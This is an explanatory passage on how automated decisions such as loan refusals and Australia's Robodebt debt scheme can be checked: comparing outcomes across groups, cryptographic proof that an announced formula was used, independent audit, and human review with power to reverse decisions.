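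The clearest difference between people and software is that people can be sanctioned. A court can order a lender to pay compensation, and an employer can dismiss an official, but threatening a formula has no useful effect. This human advantage has little to do with people having better insight into their own minds. Whoever chose and operates the software can also be sanctioned. A loan officer who signs refusals without any power to change them adds very little accountability.

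### Checks that look beyond one person's explanation

Some failures can't be seen in any single explanation, even a faithful one. Four other kinds of check can detect them, and each would have affected Robodebt differently.

| Check | A failure it can find | Effect on Robodebt |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing outcomes | The lender refuses one group far more often than another | Would have exposed the false debts, if someone had compared them with payslips |
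| Proof that the announced procedure was followed | The lender secretly applies a stricter formula to some people | None, because the agency applied its rule as designed |
| Independent audit | Managers are ignoring legal advice | Failed in 2017, when an official misled the Ombudsman |
| Human review with power to reverse | The model leaves out a fact that matters | Worked, but for one debt at a time |

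Suppose the lender receives 1,000 applications from each of two ethnic groups, and 300 people in each group have low incomes. Of these low-income applicants, 60 in the first group and 180 in the second live in flagged postcodes. The loan model would refuse 6 per cent of the first group and 18 per cent of the second. Every refused applicant would get the same accurate letter about income and postcode. Comparing outcomes would show that the second group was refused three times as often, which none of the letters would reveal.

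The difference alone would not prove that the lender had acted unlawfully. The lender might argue that low-paid people in flagged areas repay less often, but it would need evidence, which would be hard to collect because a lender never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. Comparing outcomes also requires recording each applicant's group, which lenders may be reluctant or unable to do.

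*Accountable Algorithms* (2017), a law review article by Joshua Kroll and colleagues in computer science and law, proposes a way for an organisation to prove that it followed its announced procedure. A lender, for example, would first publish a cryptographic commitment, a kind of digital seal on its formula. The seal would reveal nothing about the formula, but the lender could not change the formula later without being detected. For each applicant, the lender would then publish a mathematical proof that the sealed formula, applied to that person's data, gives the stated result. Anyone could verify the proof without seeing the formula.

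This proof would catch a lender that secretly refused people from one street at 35 points instead of 50. A letter could be faithful to the stricter formula without revealing that other applicants faced a different one. The proof does not show that the formula is lawful or that the data are true, so Robodebt would have passed if this were the only check. A regulator could, however, inspect the sealed formula in private and know that it was the one in use.

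An independent auditor can examine the formula, the data and the paperwork together. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended that the government make its business rules and algorithms available to independent experts, and consider giving a public body the power to audit automated decisions. The recommendation lists technical aspects, fairness, bias and ease of use as matters to audit, but not lawfulness. Robodebt's central fault was that it was unlawful, so an auditor who kept to that list could miss a similar problem.

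The Ombudsman's 2017 investigation shows that an independent investigator also needs reliable information. The Royal Commission therefore also recommended a legal duty on public servants to help with the Ombudsman's investigations, stronger powers to obtain information, and a log of communications with the department under investigation. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, the government has since implemented the recommendations about agencies' responses to the Ombudsman.

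A human reviewer can consider facts that the model has no input for. Suppose a loan applicant is refused because of her low income, but her income is low only because she is on unpaid leave, and she returns to a well-paid job next month. Her recorded income is correct, the formula works as intended, and the explanation is faithful. A reviewer who reads her employment contract can still see that the refusal makes no sense and reverse it.

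Reviewers with legal authority can go further and reject the rule itself, as Australian tribunals did with averaging. Their decisions helped the people who had appealed, but the agency kept sending demands to everyone else. The Royal Commission recommended that the agency tell senior officials about legally significant tribunal decisions, and that the tribunal's successor publish them. Publication would let someone with a similar debt find out that another person had already won.
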